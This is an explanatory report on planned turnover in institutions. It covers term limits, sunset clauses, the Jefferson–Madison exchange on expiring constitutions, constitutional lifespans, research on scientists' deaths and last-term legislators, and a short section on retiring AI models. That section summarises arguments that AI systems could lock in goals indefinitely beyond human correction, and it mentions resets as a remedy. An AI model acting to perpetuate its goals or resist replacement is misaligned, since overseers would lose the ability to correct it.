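# Planned turnover: term limits, sunset clauses and the retirement of AI systems

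## What planned turnover is and why societies use it

Planned turnover is the replacement of a person, rule, organisation or system because a set term has ended, whether or not anyone has found a fault. Familiar forms include fixed terms for presidents, retirement ages for judges, and laws that lapse unless a legislature renews them. For example, Gustavo Petro left Colombia's presidential palace on 7 August 2026, at the end of his four-year term, and Abelardo de la Espriella succeeded him, as La Verdad's *Petro se despide de la Casa de Nariño en su último acto* (2026) reported. As he left, Petro remarked that people had said he would stay in the building, according to Semana's *Gustavo Petro se despidió de la Casa de Nariño* (2026). Lewin (2026), in *Colombia bids farewell to the government that promised four years of left‑wing*, described a term full of promises, noise and controversy. A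 quiet and successful term would have ended on the same date, so nobody had to decide that day whether Petro had governed well.

Three weeks earlier Hungary had ended a presidency in a different way. Parliament had elected Tamás Sulyok in 2024 to a five-year term ending in March 2029. In April 2026 Viktor Orbán, whose party had put Sulyok in office, lost an election to Péter Magyar. Magyar accused Sulyok of failing to stand in the way of antidemocratic steps by Orbán's government, and Sulyok refused to resign (Spike, *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term*, 2026). Magyar's party then used its two-thirds majority to pass a constitutional amendment that ended Sulyok's term early. Sulyok signed it on 18 July, protesting that it violated constitutional principles (Xinhua, *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate*, 2026).

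The Hungarian case is an example of removal for fault, in which an incumbent is replaced because someone has shown that the incumbent performs badly or did wrong. (The incumbent is whoever or whatever holds a role now, and the successor is whoever or whatever takes it over.) People can disagree about whether fault has been shown. Magyar thought the president had neglected the duties of the office, Sulyok thought the government was trampling on the rule of law, and a parliamentary majority settled the matter.

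Many errors can be corrected without replacing whoever or whatever made them. A court can overturn a minister's decision while the minister stays in office, and a legislature can amend a bad paragraph and leave the rest of the law alone. Error correction means finding and undoing mistakes, whether by revising the incumbent or by replacing it. Revision usually takes less effort, but it requires an incumbent who will accept correction or an authority strong enough to impose it.

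Setting a departure date in advance lets someone leave without being accused of a fault, which can be hard to prove. An incumbent often controls the records, the budget and the careers of the people who would have to give evidence, and that control tends to grow with time in office. Removing someone for a fault also causes conflict. Hungary needed its 17th constitutional amendment to remove a head of state about two years and seven months early, and the dispute over whether this was legitimate continued after the amendment was signed.

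A fixed end date also limits how long an error can last. Suppose a term lasts T years, the incumbent makes a lasting mistake at a random moment within it, and the successor does not repeat the mistake. The mistake then survives T/2 years on average and never more than T, even if nobody notices it. Removal for fault sets no such limit, because someone must first detect the fault and have the power to act. The limit does not hold if the successor repeats the mistake, which may happen if the successor shares the incumbent's views or owes the job to the incumbent. A fixed end date also removes good incumbents, along with what they have learned.

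### Four questions about any end date

The devices societies use for planned turnover have different names in different fields of law. A *term limit* caps how long, or how many times, one person may hold an office. A *mandatory retirement age* is the age at which a person must leave a post, whatever their performance. A *sunset clause* ends a law, agency or power on a set date unless someone renews it. *Charter renewal* is the periodic decision on whether an organisation may continue to exist or operate, and on what terms. *Model retirement* is the withdrawal of an AI model, after which it no longer answers requests. These devices differ in what triggers the end, what happens if nobody acts, what ends, and who picks the successor.

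The trigger for planned turnover can be a date, an age or an event. A wartime power may end with the war, and a commission of inquiry may dissolve when it delivers its report. But someone has to declare the war over or the report complete, and that may be the person who would lose the power. Dates and ages leave less room for this conflict of interest.

Under an expiry default, something ends unless someone acts to renew it. Most ordinary statutes have the opposite default and continue until repealed. When a legislature is evenly split over a law, the default decides the outcome. Under an expiry default, the law lapses because its supporters lack a majority to renew it, but with the same split, a law that continues until repealed stays in force because its opponents lack a majority to repeal it.

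| Device | Trigger | If nobody acts | What ends | Who picks the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term limit | Date: the end of the last permitted term | The holder's legal authority lapses | One person's hold on an office | Voters, a parliament or an appointing body |
| Mandatory retirement age | Age | The holder leaves the post | One person's tenure | Whoever appoints to the post |
| Sunset clause | Date written into the law | The law, agency or power lapses | A rule or an organisation | The legislature, which may also choose to have no successor |
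| Charter renewal | Date written into the charter | Usually the permission to operate lapses | An organisation, or its right to operate | The authority that grants charters |
| Model retirement | Date that the developer announces | The model stops answering requests | Access to a machine; copies may survive | The developer, and customers who choose among the remaining models |

An office or law that ends on a set date can leave a gap. Under Hungary's constitution, if the presidency falls vacant, the speaker of parliament exercises the president's duties and parliament must elect a new president within 30 days. A sunset clause includes no such stand-in unless its drafters add one.

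The choice of successor can matter more than the date of the handover. CIVICUS's *Autocracy by legal means* (2026) reports that in Zimbabwe, parliament will now choose the president instead of voters, and that in Cameroon, an appointed vice-president could take over without an election. If the outgoing group controls the choice, an office can change hands on time without any change to the policies its critics object to.

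Rules about dates and ages can also be aimed at particular people. The summary of The Straits Times' *Hungary’s Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026) lists the president's removal alongside new rules that affect Orbán's allies, including a 12-year limit for lawmakers and compulsory retirement at 70 for Constitutional Court judges. When a new majority writes a general rule knowing whom it will affect first, the first application works much like removal for fault. The rule fully becomes planned turnover only when it applies to people nobody had in mind when it was written.

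### Death as turnover that nobody decided

Death removed people from power long before anyone drafted a sunset clause. It ends the tenure of a king or a life-tenured judge without a vote or a finding of fault. In the terms of the four questions, the trigger is an event, inaction cannot postpone it, and it ends one person's hold on an office while the office, the laws and the person's appointees remain. The human lifespan therefore sets a rough limit on how long one person's mistakes can dominate an institution, and Thomas Jefferson used mortality to argue for laws that expire in a 1789 letter. But death is a poor schedule, because it may take an able person early and leave a harmful one in place for fifty years.

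Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, thought that science relied on turnover. He wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up used to it. Studies of scientific revolutions have found little support for this, since established scientists do not seem slower than novices to accept a great new theory. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the idea on ordinary research, where no overwhelming discovery forces anyone to change sides. The study is a natural experiment, meaning that circumstance and not the researchers assigned the treatment, which was the death of a leading scientist.

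They began with 12,935 elite academic life scientists, people with exceptional funding, citations, patents, prizes or academy memberships, and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61. To map the subfields these scientists had worked in, they took each article that a scientist had published as last author in the final five years of life. In the life sciences, the last author is the head of the laboratory. For each of these articles, an algorithm from PubMed, the US database of biomedical papers, collected the articles closest in subject. The algorithm compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords, not citations or collaborations, so the star's own circle does not define the subfield. This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star.

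They matched these with 31,142 subfields around 5,809 stars who had not died. Each match started from an article in the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, whose last author was within five years of the dead scientist's age. They compared the change in yearly publications after the death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths.

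Excluding the star's own papers, publications by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the matched subfields, while publications by people who had never collaborated with the star rose by 8.6 per cent. Both effects grew with time, and after five years the outsiders' gain fully offset the collaborators' loss. The gain was largest among the papers that were later cited most. The estimated increase was about 38 per cent for the top 1 per cent of papers, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. The newcomers were mostly scientists from other subfields, not beginners. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent literature and on sources from outside the subfield.

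Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a dominant figure was enough to deter outsiders while the star was alive. Deliberate obstruction by the stars fits the facts poorly, since only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder, in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders' publications rose by about 18 per cent after the death of a star with above-median funding, compared with about 1 per cent after the death of a less well-funded star. Entry was weaker where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or wrote many editorials, though these comparisons are correlations and not all of them are statistically firm.

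The study supports the idea that a long-standing incumbent can hold back newcomers without meaning to, but it gives much weaker support for any particular end date. Most of the effect comes from scientists who died relatively young. The estimate for older stars is small and imprecise, yet older people are the ones a retirement age removes. The outsiders also wrote no more papers in total than before; they moved their effort from other subfields. A star who expects to die may name heirs, which Azoulay and colleagues call "intellectual estate planning", and anyone with a known leaving date can do the same. It is somewhat reassuring that the main results held for both sudden and anticipated deaths. Azoulay and colleagues drew no policy conclusions, partly because a dominant figure may help a young field by keeping it together.

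*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats this kind of evidence as a variant of Planck's remark, in which incumbents' position and influence cause more of the inertia than their age does. Others put more weight on age. In May 2026 Haochuan Cui and colleagues reported in *Science* that, among 64,385 scientists with careers of 40 years or more, the chance of writing a highly "disruptive" paper fell sharply over their careers. They also linked the end of mandatory retirement in American universities in 1994 to a shift towards citing older work. Co-author Lingfei Wu told Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that ageing people "are just creative differently" and tend to recombine what they know. Co-author James Evans gave a partly social explanation in the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, saying that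 well-known scholars face pressure to return to the work that made them known.

The claim about retirement depends on a measure called the disruption index. For a given paper, let i be the number of later papers that cite it and none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only the references. The index is (i − j)/(i + j + k), which runs from −1 to 1. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that three later papers are enough for a positive score, since i = 2, j = 1 and k = 0 gives 0.33. When they used Cui's data to rank countries by their share of papers with a positive score, Iraq came first with 57.5 per cent and Nigeria second with 56 per cent.

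Their objection to the 1994 result is more serious for the case for retirement ages. The gap between American and British papers in the age of cited work was statistically significant in only two years, 1998 and 1999, and was about 0.3 years. In a second database, the Web of Science, the averages for 1995 to 2024 were nearly identical, at 10 years for the United States and 9.9 for Britain. Larrègue and Gingras also observe that the age of cited work had been rising in both countries since long before 1994. That alone would not invalidate a comparison between countries, which cancels out shared trends, but the matching averages leave little difference for the end of mandatory retirement to explain. The counts in the study of star deaths do not use the index, and for now they are the better evidence that turnover among scientists changes what a field works on.

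### A program need not age or die

The incumbents discussed so far would all leave eventually, even without a schedule, but software does not have to. Since about 2023, companies have been giving AI systems work that people used to do, and explaining what an end date would mean for these systems requires a few terms. A *model* is a program, produced by training on large amounts of data, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour; anyone who has them can copy them exactly. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. An *agent* is a model together with the memory, tools and permissions that let it carry out tasks over time.

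A model's weights don't wear out the way a body does, though machines break and developers already withdraw old models on announced dates. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers the extreme case, in which AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Digital error correction could then keep a detailed statement of someone's goals intact for millions of years, and copies in many places would protect it against local accidents. An institution run by such systems could keep pursuing those goals until something outside stopped it. The paper lists generational change among the current causes of drift in values, and human immortality as one condition under which the world's values might settle permanently. It calls this sort of outcome lock-in, a state in which values or power arrangements can no longer change for a very long time.

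These are claims about what is feasible, not forecasts that anyone will build such an institution. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that some stability may be necessary for liberal democracy to survive in the long run. It also concedes that a system that keeps learning may drift from its original goals, and one remedy it proposes is to reset such systems often to a well-tested state.

A reset replaces one AI instance with another, as turnover does, but it has the opposite purpose. The successor starts from the same weights, including any faults they contain, without anything the previous instance had learned that might have corrected them. An end date for an AI system would therefore have to specify whether it applies to the instance, the weights or the whole agent, and what the successor may inherit.

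## Constitutions that expire: Jefferson's proposal and Madison's reply

In the summer of 1789 Thomas Jefferson was the American minister in Paris, where a revolutionary assembly had begun to write a constitution. On 6 September he wrote to James Madison, a leading member of the first United States Congress, to ask whether one generation has the right to bind another. He thought it did not, and he used a mortality table to work out how long any law, including a constitution, could rightfully last.

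### Jefferson's argument

The argument runs in four steps.

1. The earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. A usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it yields without using up the thing itself. The dead have no rights over it.
2. Nobody can therefore pledge land beyond their own lifetime. Heirs who pay a dead parent's debts do so because their society's law requires it, and the society could have made a different law.
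3. A generation has only the rights its members have, so it cannot bind the next generation either. A court can make one citizen pay another, but no such authority stands above two generations, which Jefferson compared to independent nations.
4. Constitutions and laws govern persons and property, and both belong to the living. A law therefore loses its authority when the people who made it are gone.

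Jefferson started from the idea that the earth belongs to the living. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls this a cliché by Jefferson's day, since writers on natural law had insisted on it from at least the seventeenth century. Jefferson took it much further, and to do so he needed a date on which a constitution would expire.

Jefferson began with an imaginary generation whose members are all born on one day, reach 21 together and die together 34 years later. The mortality records he used gave 34 years as the average time left to a 21-year-old. Members of this generation could bind themselves for 34 years at age 21, for 33 at 22, and for only one at 54. In a real society people die and come of age every day, so he set the limit at the moment when most of the adults alive at the start are dead. The French naturalist Buffon had published a table of 23,994 deaths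 by age. Jefferson calculated that a society with that many births a year, and deaths at those ages, would have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires" after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces it longer is using force without right.

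Public debt was the case Jefferson cared about most. He imagined that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled all the rent from the land of France, and argued that the French of 1789 would not have had to hand over their country to the Genoese. He wanted France to declare in its new constitution that no public debt could run beyond 19 years. He expected this to make lenders more careful and wars harder for governments to finance.

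### What the number depends on

Under recent American death rates, Jefferson's method gives a term of roughly 29 years instead of 19. In a population of constant size, the number of people above a given age equals the number who reach that age each year multiplied by the average number of years they have left. Of every 100,000 people born, about 99,000 reach 21, with some 57 years left, and about 92,000 reach 50, with some 30 years left. With 100,000 births a year, that makes about 5.6 million people over 21 and 2.8 million over 50. The founders are all over 21 at the start, so after 29 years the survivors are all over 50, and about half of the original number remain.

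Real populations change in size, so the length of the term depends on what one counts. The Inlander, a newspaper in Spokane, Washington, used current demographic trends and got about 24 years. It ended the term when only half of the current electorate had been old enough to vote at the start. In a growing electorate, this happens before half the original voters have died, because new voters increase the total.

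Jefferson did not separate the two ways of counting, and he had no need to in a population of constant size. If nobody dies and nobody is born, Jefferson's term never ends, because the founders never die. The two counts give completely different results if nobody dies but the population doubles every six months. The term counted in deaths still never ends, but the founders make up only half the population after six months, a quarter after a year and about one in a thousand after five years.

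| Population | Half the founding adults are dead after | Newcomers make up half after |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon's death rates, constant size | 18 years 8 months | the same |
| Recent American death rates, constant size | about 29 years | the same |
| No deaths and no births | never | never |
| No deaths, doubling every six months | never | six months |

In a simple model, the founders' share of a population depends only on how fast new members join. Let b be the yearly rate at which new members join and d the yearly death rate, and assume that both stay constant and that everyone runs the same risk of dying. After t years, a fraction e^(−dt) of the founders is alive, and the population has changed by a factor of e^((b−d)t). Dividing the first by the second cancels the death rate and gives the founders' share, e^(−bt), which falls to half after (ln 2)/b years. Human death rates rise steeply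 with age, so this is only an approximation for people, but it separates two complaints that Jefferson combined, that the people who made a law are dead and that most of those living under it never had a say.

Neither complaint arises in the deathless population with no births, so Jefferson's argument would give its members no reason to reopen any law, however bad. But people who live forever can still make mistakes, and a law can go out of date while its authors are alive. In the population that doubles every six months, a rule that tracked the newcomers would end each law before anyone could tell whether it worked. If the purpose of an end date is to correct errors, the term should depend on how long mistakes take to show and how much work it takes to renew a law, and mortality tables don't measure either.

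### Why the power to repeal may not be enough

Jefferson expected the objection that a generation free to repeal a law is as free as if the law had lapsed. His answer, which does not depend on mortality, was that repeal would be just as good if every government always carried out the majority's will "fairly and without impediment", but none does. The people cannot assemble by themselves, and their representation is unequal. Factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts members, and every proposal must pass various checks. He concluded that a law with an end date is "much more manageable" than one that stays in force until repealed.

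The default can greatly change a law's chance of survival. Suppose a law needs the consent of three bodies, and each independently has an even chance of favouring it when the question comes up again. If the law continues until repealed, all three must agree to repeal it, which happens one time in eight, so it survives seven times in eight. If it expires unless renewed, the same three bodies must all agree to renew it, so it survives only one time in eight.

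The example also shows the weakness Madison noticed in Jefferson's case. The obstacles that protect a bad law from repeal will also stop the renewal of a good one. Madison granted that the chance to reject a law protects people against oppression better than the power to repeal it does. But he added that, for the ordinary laws on which property depends, the same obstacles would make that chance a poor protection against anarchy. Obstruction therefore favours expiry by default where a lapse does little harm and a bad law does a great deal, as with an emergency power to detain people, and permanence where a lapse is the greater danger, as with the rules that settle who owns a house. Legislatures have tried expiry on ordinary laws and on charters, and this report covers the evidence later.

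### Madison's reply on debts, property and consent

Madison replied on 4 February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one and said he would gladly see Congress adopt the principle as a curb on "unjust or unnecessary burdens" for later generations, though he had little hope that it would. But he doubted that the principle could work as a general rule, and divided the acts of a society into constitutions, laws that a legislature cannot revoke (such as those that create a public debt), and ordinary laws.

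Madison attacked the first step of Jefferson's argument about debts. He argued that the earth is a gift to the living only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. He added that some debts, such as the cost of repelling a conquest, also benefit people not yet born. If a bridge that lasts 50 years is paid for with a loan at 5 per cent, the rate in Jefferson's Genoese example, repaying the loan over 50 years costs about 5.5 per cent of the price each year. Under Jefferson's limit the repayments rise to 8.3 per cent a year for 19 years, and people then use the bridge for 31 years without paying for it. Madison proposed instead that the debts passed on should not exceed the value passed on. That is fairer to the generation that builds the bridge and would still rule out Jefferson's example of a loan spent on feasting. However, someone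 has to judge what each debt is worth to posterity, and that is likely to be the government that wants to borrow. A 19-year cap is cruder but doesn't require that judgment.

Madison worried more about property. If all ordinary laws lapsed together, most property rights would lapse with them unless the legislature had renewed the laws in time, and those who wanted the old distribution back would fight those who wanted a new one. That possibility would lower the value of property, and more so as the date approached. Land that yields $1,000 a year is worth $20,000 at a 5 per cent discount rate if the title is permanent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the title will not be renewed, the land is worth about $19,200 when the deadline is 19 years away and about $18,100 when it is one year away. Madison was therefore right that the risk would lower property values more as the deadline approached,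 though the loss is modest when renewal is likely. At even odds of renewal, the land would be worth only about $10,500 one year before the deadline.

The harm Madison described comes from rights whose survival depends on a vote that nobody can predict. An end date does not always cause it. Jefferson wanted copyrights to last 19 years instead of 14, and a buyer of such a copyright would know exactly when it would expire.

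Madison's last objection concerned consent. He thought a majority's right to bind the minority came from an agreement people made for convenience, not from nature, and that before this agreement only unanimous decisions could bind anyone. If silence never counts as agreement, then whenever people come of age, either they must expressly accept majority rule or the whole society must re-enact its laws unanimously. Madison saw no way to avoid this except to infer assent where nobody openly dissents.

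This objection is stronger than it may seem, because even under Jefferson's scheme someone who turns 21 the day after a law passes lives under it for almost 19 years without having voted on it. Jefferson therefore also has to rely on unspoken assent. But Madison's doctrine has its own difficulty, since people may be silent because they are content or because they have no way to be heard. Madison admitted that the doctrine could be dangerous, but thought wise plans of government could remedy that danger more easily than the difficulties of Jefferson's rule.

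### How long constitutions last

Madison also feared that a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that age brings. Testing this requires data on how long constitutions last and whether age protects them. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to list every constitution that an independent state adopted between 1789 and 2006. They counted a change as a replacement when it bypassed the old document's amendment procedure. Of 792 constitutional systems, 192 were still in force, 518 had been replaced and 82 had ended in formal suspension.

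Constitutions lasted 17 years on average, and half had ended by age 18. About 7 per cent lasted less than two years, and 19 per cent were expected to reach 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, estimated that half survive to age 19, which happens to be the term Jefferson proposed.

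Countries tended to replace their constitutions in crises. A coup roughly doubled the yearly risk of replacement, defeat in war raised it by about half, and new constitutions in neighbouring countries also raised it. Design mattered too. The risk was about 43 per cent lower where a court could review laws against the constitution. A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for one that was hard to amend.

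This evidence gives some support to Madison's point about age. The risk of replacement peaked at around age ten and again at around 35, and it did not clearly fall until a constitution was nearly 50. A 19-year limit would end every constitution long before that age. But the finding on amendment suggests that people can respect a constitution even if its text changes. The Local reports that Ginsburg and Melton attribute the 200-year survival of Norway's constitution to how easily it can be amended. Only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have ever reached 100 years. Norwegian legislators can vote on a proposed amendment only after the next general election, so voters get a say first. By contrast, Brazil's 1934 constitution had few defenders when President Getúlio Vargas declared it void in 1937.

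Elkins and colleagues also asked whether stable democracies can function with the turnover Jefferson wanted, and concluded that they "cannot or, at least, have not", naming France as one of the few exceptions. This is limited evidence against Jefferson's proposal, because the constitutions in their data ended through replacement or suspension, many of them around coups and lost wars. Countries in turmoil both lose constitutions and struggle to stay democratic, and Elkins and colleagues declined to draw causal conclusions from the link between long-lived constitutions and democracy. A planned expiry, with the date known 19 years ahead and a successor ready, would be a different event. Their data do show that a new constitution need not bring new rulers or better government. The Dominican Republic, for example, adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, through long stretches of authoritarian rule.

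### Asking the voters on a schedule

Madison's most practical worry was an interregnum, a period with no lawful government. If a constitution ends on a fixed date and the nation has not agreed on another, nobody has clear authority to collect taxes, try cases or even hold the vote on a replacement. The three-body example suggests that this could easily happen, since a new constitution usually needs wider agreement than an ordinary law.

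Jefferson later made a milder proposal. In a letter to Samuel Kercheval of 12 July 1816, he kept the 19-year calculation but asked only that the constitution provide a "solemn opportunity" to revise it every nineteen or twenty years. The old constitution would stay in force unless the people replaced it. He mocked people who treated constitutions as too sacred to touch, but also said that he was no advocate of "frequent & untried changes".

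Some American states have a similar rule. According to Ballotpedia's *Convention-referred constitutional amendment*, the constitutions of 14 states require officials to ask voters at fixed intervals whether to call a convention. The interval is 10 years in Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, 16 in Michigan and 20 in the rest. The legislature does not have to approve the question, which removes one of the obstacles Jefferson complained about.

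Voters in New York, Maryland, Hawaii and New Hampshire called conventions in the 1960s and 1970s, but no state's voters have called one since Rhode Island's did in 1984. *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 36 votes between 1986 and 2022, none of which produced a convention. New Hampshire came within a percentage point of a majority in 1992 and again in 2002. In New York, 83 per cent voted no in 2017.

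On 3 November 2026, Michigan asked its voters whether to call a convention. They had already refused one in 1978, 1994 and 2010, and Michigan Public's *The Mids* (2026) noted in August that the proposal had "no real movement behind it". If voters had said yes, delegates from each state legislative district would have met in October 2027 to draft a new constitution. The old one would have stayed in effect if voters had then rejected the draft (WCMU, 2026), so the procedure carried no risk of the interregnum Madison feared.

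Michigan voters heavily rejected the proposed constitutional convention. When the Associated Press called the result, with 15 per cent of the votes counted, 75.5 per cent were against (Dailey, *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*, 2026). Voters will face the question again in 2042 (Citizens Research Council, *Michigan Constitutional Issues*, 2026).

Madison had predicted that periodic revision would create harmful factions that might not otherwise exist. Michigan's vote did create a new coalition, but it united existing opponents in defence of the current constitution. Planned Parenthood of Michigan and Right to Life of Michigan, which disagree about abortion, both opposed the convention. Labour, business and advocacy groups spent nearly $3 million against it (House 2026, *Michigan elections*). They argued that a convention would waste money and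 let special interests rewrite provisions that voters had approved, including the 2022 abortion amendment. An official of the state Chamber of Commerce warned of "years of uncertainty and gridlock".

The repeated refusals may support Madison's inference of assent from silence, since voters mostly say no when officials ask them directly. In most of these votes, an expiring constitution would have forced a state to rewrite its constitution against the wishes of the majority. But a vote against a convention doesn't show that people approve of every clause. They may fear what delegates would do, or only one side may have had money to campaign. Michigan's voters also had less reason to reopen all the rules because they could change one at a time. On the same day, they approved a ballot initiative that bans campaign spending by regulated utilities and large state contractors.

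In a few states the legislature obstructed a convention even though the question came up on schedule. In Maryland in 2010, 54.4 per cent of those who answered the question wanted a convention, and a slim majority did in Hawaii in 1996. In both states the legislature argued that the law required a majority of everyone who had voted in the election, so leaving the question blank counted as assent to the existing constitution.

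Oklahoma's constitution required the legislature to ask voters in 1990 whether they wanted a constitutional convention, but the legislature refused. In 1994 it proposed deleting the requirement. Voters rejected the change, and the legislature still did not ask them whether they wanted a convention.

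## Term limits: what they correct, what they cost and how leaders evade them

A term limit removes an incumbent even if most voters want that person to stay. By contrast, when American states hold scheduled votes on whether to rewrite their constitutions, voters can keep what they have, and they nearly always do. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues report in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020) that 43 per cent of the world's constitutions limit the tenure of the chief executive. The share exceeds 60 per cent where voters elect the president directly. The United States permanently bars presidents from being elected a third time. Many countries make a president leave after two terms but allow a return once someone else has served, and some, mostly in Latin America, allow only a single term.

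Elections already give voters a way to remove a bad president, so term limits need a further justification. The usual one is that holding office makes a person hard to beat. A president becomes famous and, over several terms, fills the courts and agencies with loyal appointees. Versteeg and colleagues describe the fear that the whole government eventually becomes the president's agent, leaving nobody to check the president or run a fair election.

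Incumbents also face weaker opponents. Ban, Llaudet and Snyder (2014), in *Challenger Quality and the Incumbency Advantage*, studied American state legislatures, where term limits open some seats on a known date regardless of the incumbent's record. They found strong evidence that experienced politicians choose strategically when to run. The outsiders who stayed away from a star scientist's subfield until the star died behaved similarly. An easy victory over a weak field is therefore weaker evidence of an incumbent's performance than it seems.

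Term limits can help even autocrats. If rivals inside a ruling party know the top job will fall vacant, they have a reason to compete for promotion. Otherwise they may plot a coup.

### Hamilton's objections

Thomas Jefferson thought the lack of a presidential term limit was one of the worst defects of the United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton defended the omission in *Federalist* No. 72 (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays that urged New Yorkers to ratify the document. He expected five bad results from making a president leave:

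1. A president who cannot hope to stay has less reason to behave well, because the desire for reward is one of the strongest human motives.
2. A greedy president will take as much as possible while the chance lasts, and an ambitious one may try to keep power unlawfully.
3. The country loses the experience that the president gained in office.
4. It may have to dismiss a capable leader in the middle of a war or another emergency.
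5. Policies change whenever the person does, which makes government unstable.

Hamilton also asked whether a country would be more peaceful with half a dozen former presidents wandering about "like discontented ghosts", longing for an office they could never hold again.

His first two objections concern incentives, or how people behave in office when they cannot return. A term limit also affects selection, or who holds office. It removes bad incumbents whom voters failed to vote out, along with good ones they wanted to keep.

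The two effects are hard to separate, because politicians in their last permitted term have won at least one more election than newcomers. Suppose half of all new mayors are diligent and score 10 for their work, and half are lax and score 4. The average is 7. If voters re-elect 80 per cent of the diligent mayors and 20 per cent of the lax ones, then 80 per cent of second-term mayors are diligent, and their average would be 8.8 if nobody changed. Now suppose that losing the chance of re-election lowers every score by 2. Second-term mayors then average 6.8. Someone who compared only the two averages would see a drop of 0.2 and conclude that incentives hardly matter, although each second-term mayor's score had fallen by 2.

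### Mayors and legislators in their last term

Brazilian mayors may serve at most two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports to estimate how much public money each municipality had misused. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent fewer resources than mayors who could not, which is close to what Hamilton predicted about greed. The gap was larger where residents had less access to information, perhaps because other checks on a mayor were weaker there.

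To deal with selection, Ferraz and Finan also compared mayors who had narrowly won a second term with first-term mayors who had narrowly won their first election and later won a second. Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, object that these groups may still differ, because the first barely won re-election and the second includes mayors who may have won it easily. This difference could bias the estimate in either direction.

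Fouirnaies and Hall avoided the problem by comparing legislators with their own earlier selves. They collected about 780,000 bills and 16 million recorded votes from 14 American states whose limits allow at least three terms. For each legislator they measured the number of bills sponsored, the share of floor votes in which the legislator took part, and committee work, counting one point for membership of a committee, two for a vice chair and three for a chair. They combined the three measures into an index with a standard deviation of 1 (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). They then estimated the equation

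productivity = β × (last permitted term) + legislator effect + chamber-and-term effect + error.

The legislator effect controls for everything constant about a person, such as talent. The chamber-and-term effect controls for whatever affected everyone in that legislature at that time. β measures how much a legislator's work changes when they reach their last term, relative to colleagues who could still run.

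They estimated β at −0.24, with a standard error of 0.03. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size moves a legislator from the middle of the ranking to about the 40th percentile. But the comparison colleagues had served fewer terms, so if newcomers improve quickly and then level off, the method overestimates how much veterans would have improved and overstates the drop. Party leaders may also give fewer committee posts to legislators who are about to leave, although attendance at votes, which leaders control less, fell too.

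Legislators did less work in their last term but did not move towards the political centre or the extremes, either in their overall voting or in their ratings from interest groups on subjects such as abortion, guns and taxes. This gives little support to the hope of some supporters of limits that politicians who no longer need votes will follow their own judgement more.

The value of the lost work depends on what it was. In *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives*, Aidt and Shvets found that legislators in seven American states brought less state money to their districts when they could not run again. Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $1 million, all of it to one district in a state with 100 equal districts. That district pays only $100,000 of the cost, so its legislator has a reason to ask for the project even though the state as a whole loses $9 million. Some of the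 apparent shirking by legislators who cannot run again may therefore save the state money.

A longer limit spreads the loss from a final term over more terms. If a legislator's output drops by 0.24 in the last of three terms, the average loss is 0.08 per term, and with four terms it is 0.06. With a one-term limit, every term is the last, and no incumbent has to face the voters again. This is a reason to prefer longer limits only if someone who could stay indefinitely would keep behaving like a person seeking a second or third term. Supporters of limits deny this, because they expect long-serving incumbents to become safe from defeat.

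Supporters also expected the limits on state legislators to change legislatures as institutions, but *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, by Carey, Niemi and Powell, found considerably less effect than predicted.

### What a change of government does

Evidence on what happens after an incumbent leaves comes from elections. In *Electoral Turnovers*, Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025) collected results for national elections worldwide between 1946 and 2018 and identified an incumbent candidate or party in 2,488 of them. Voters often throw out a government after a recession, so comparing all turnovers with all re-elections would mix the effects of a new government with the effects of recovery. They therefore compared elections that incumbents narrowly lost with those they narrowly won, where small accidents may have decided the result.

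Over the following four years, an index of growth, inflation, unemployment and trade improved by 0.27 standard deviations in countries where the incumbent lost, relative to those where the incumbent won. A broader index that also covers human development and the quality of democracy improved by 0.28. Most of the economic gain came from trade and lower inflation, and less from growth in income per person. Perceived corruption also fell relative to countries that re-elected the incumbent, and the gap widened during the term. Marx and colleagues think that new leaders have more reason to prove themselves and that long-serving governments deteriorate.

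A government that nearly loses an election may be worse than most, which would exaggerate the benefits of replacing it. Marx and colleagues tested for this in several ways, such as by looking at incumbents who had the bad luck to face voters when world oil prices were hurting their economies, and the results largely held.

Turnover had a worse effect in Brazilian schools. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) compared towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost with towns where it had narrowly won. New parties in office replaced many municipal employees, including school staff, and test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower as a result. Other schools in the same towns showed no such drop, which suggests that replacing staff caused the decline.

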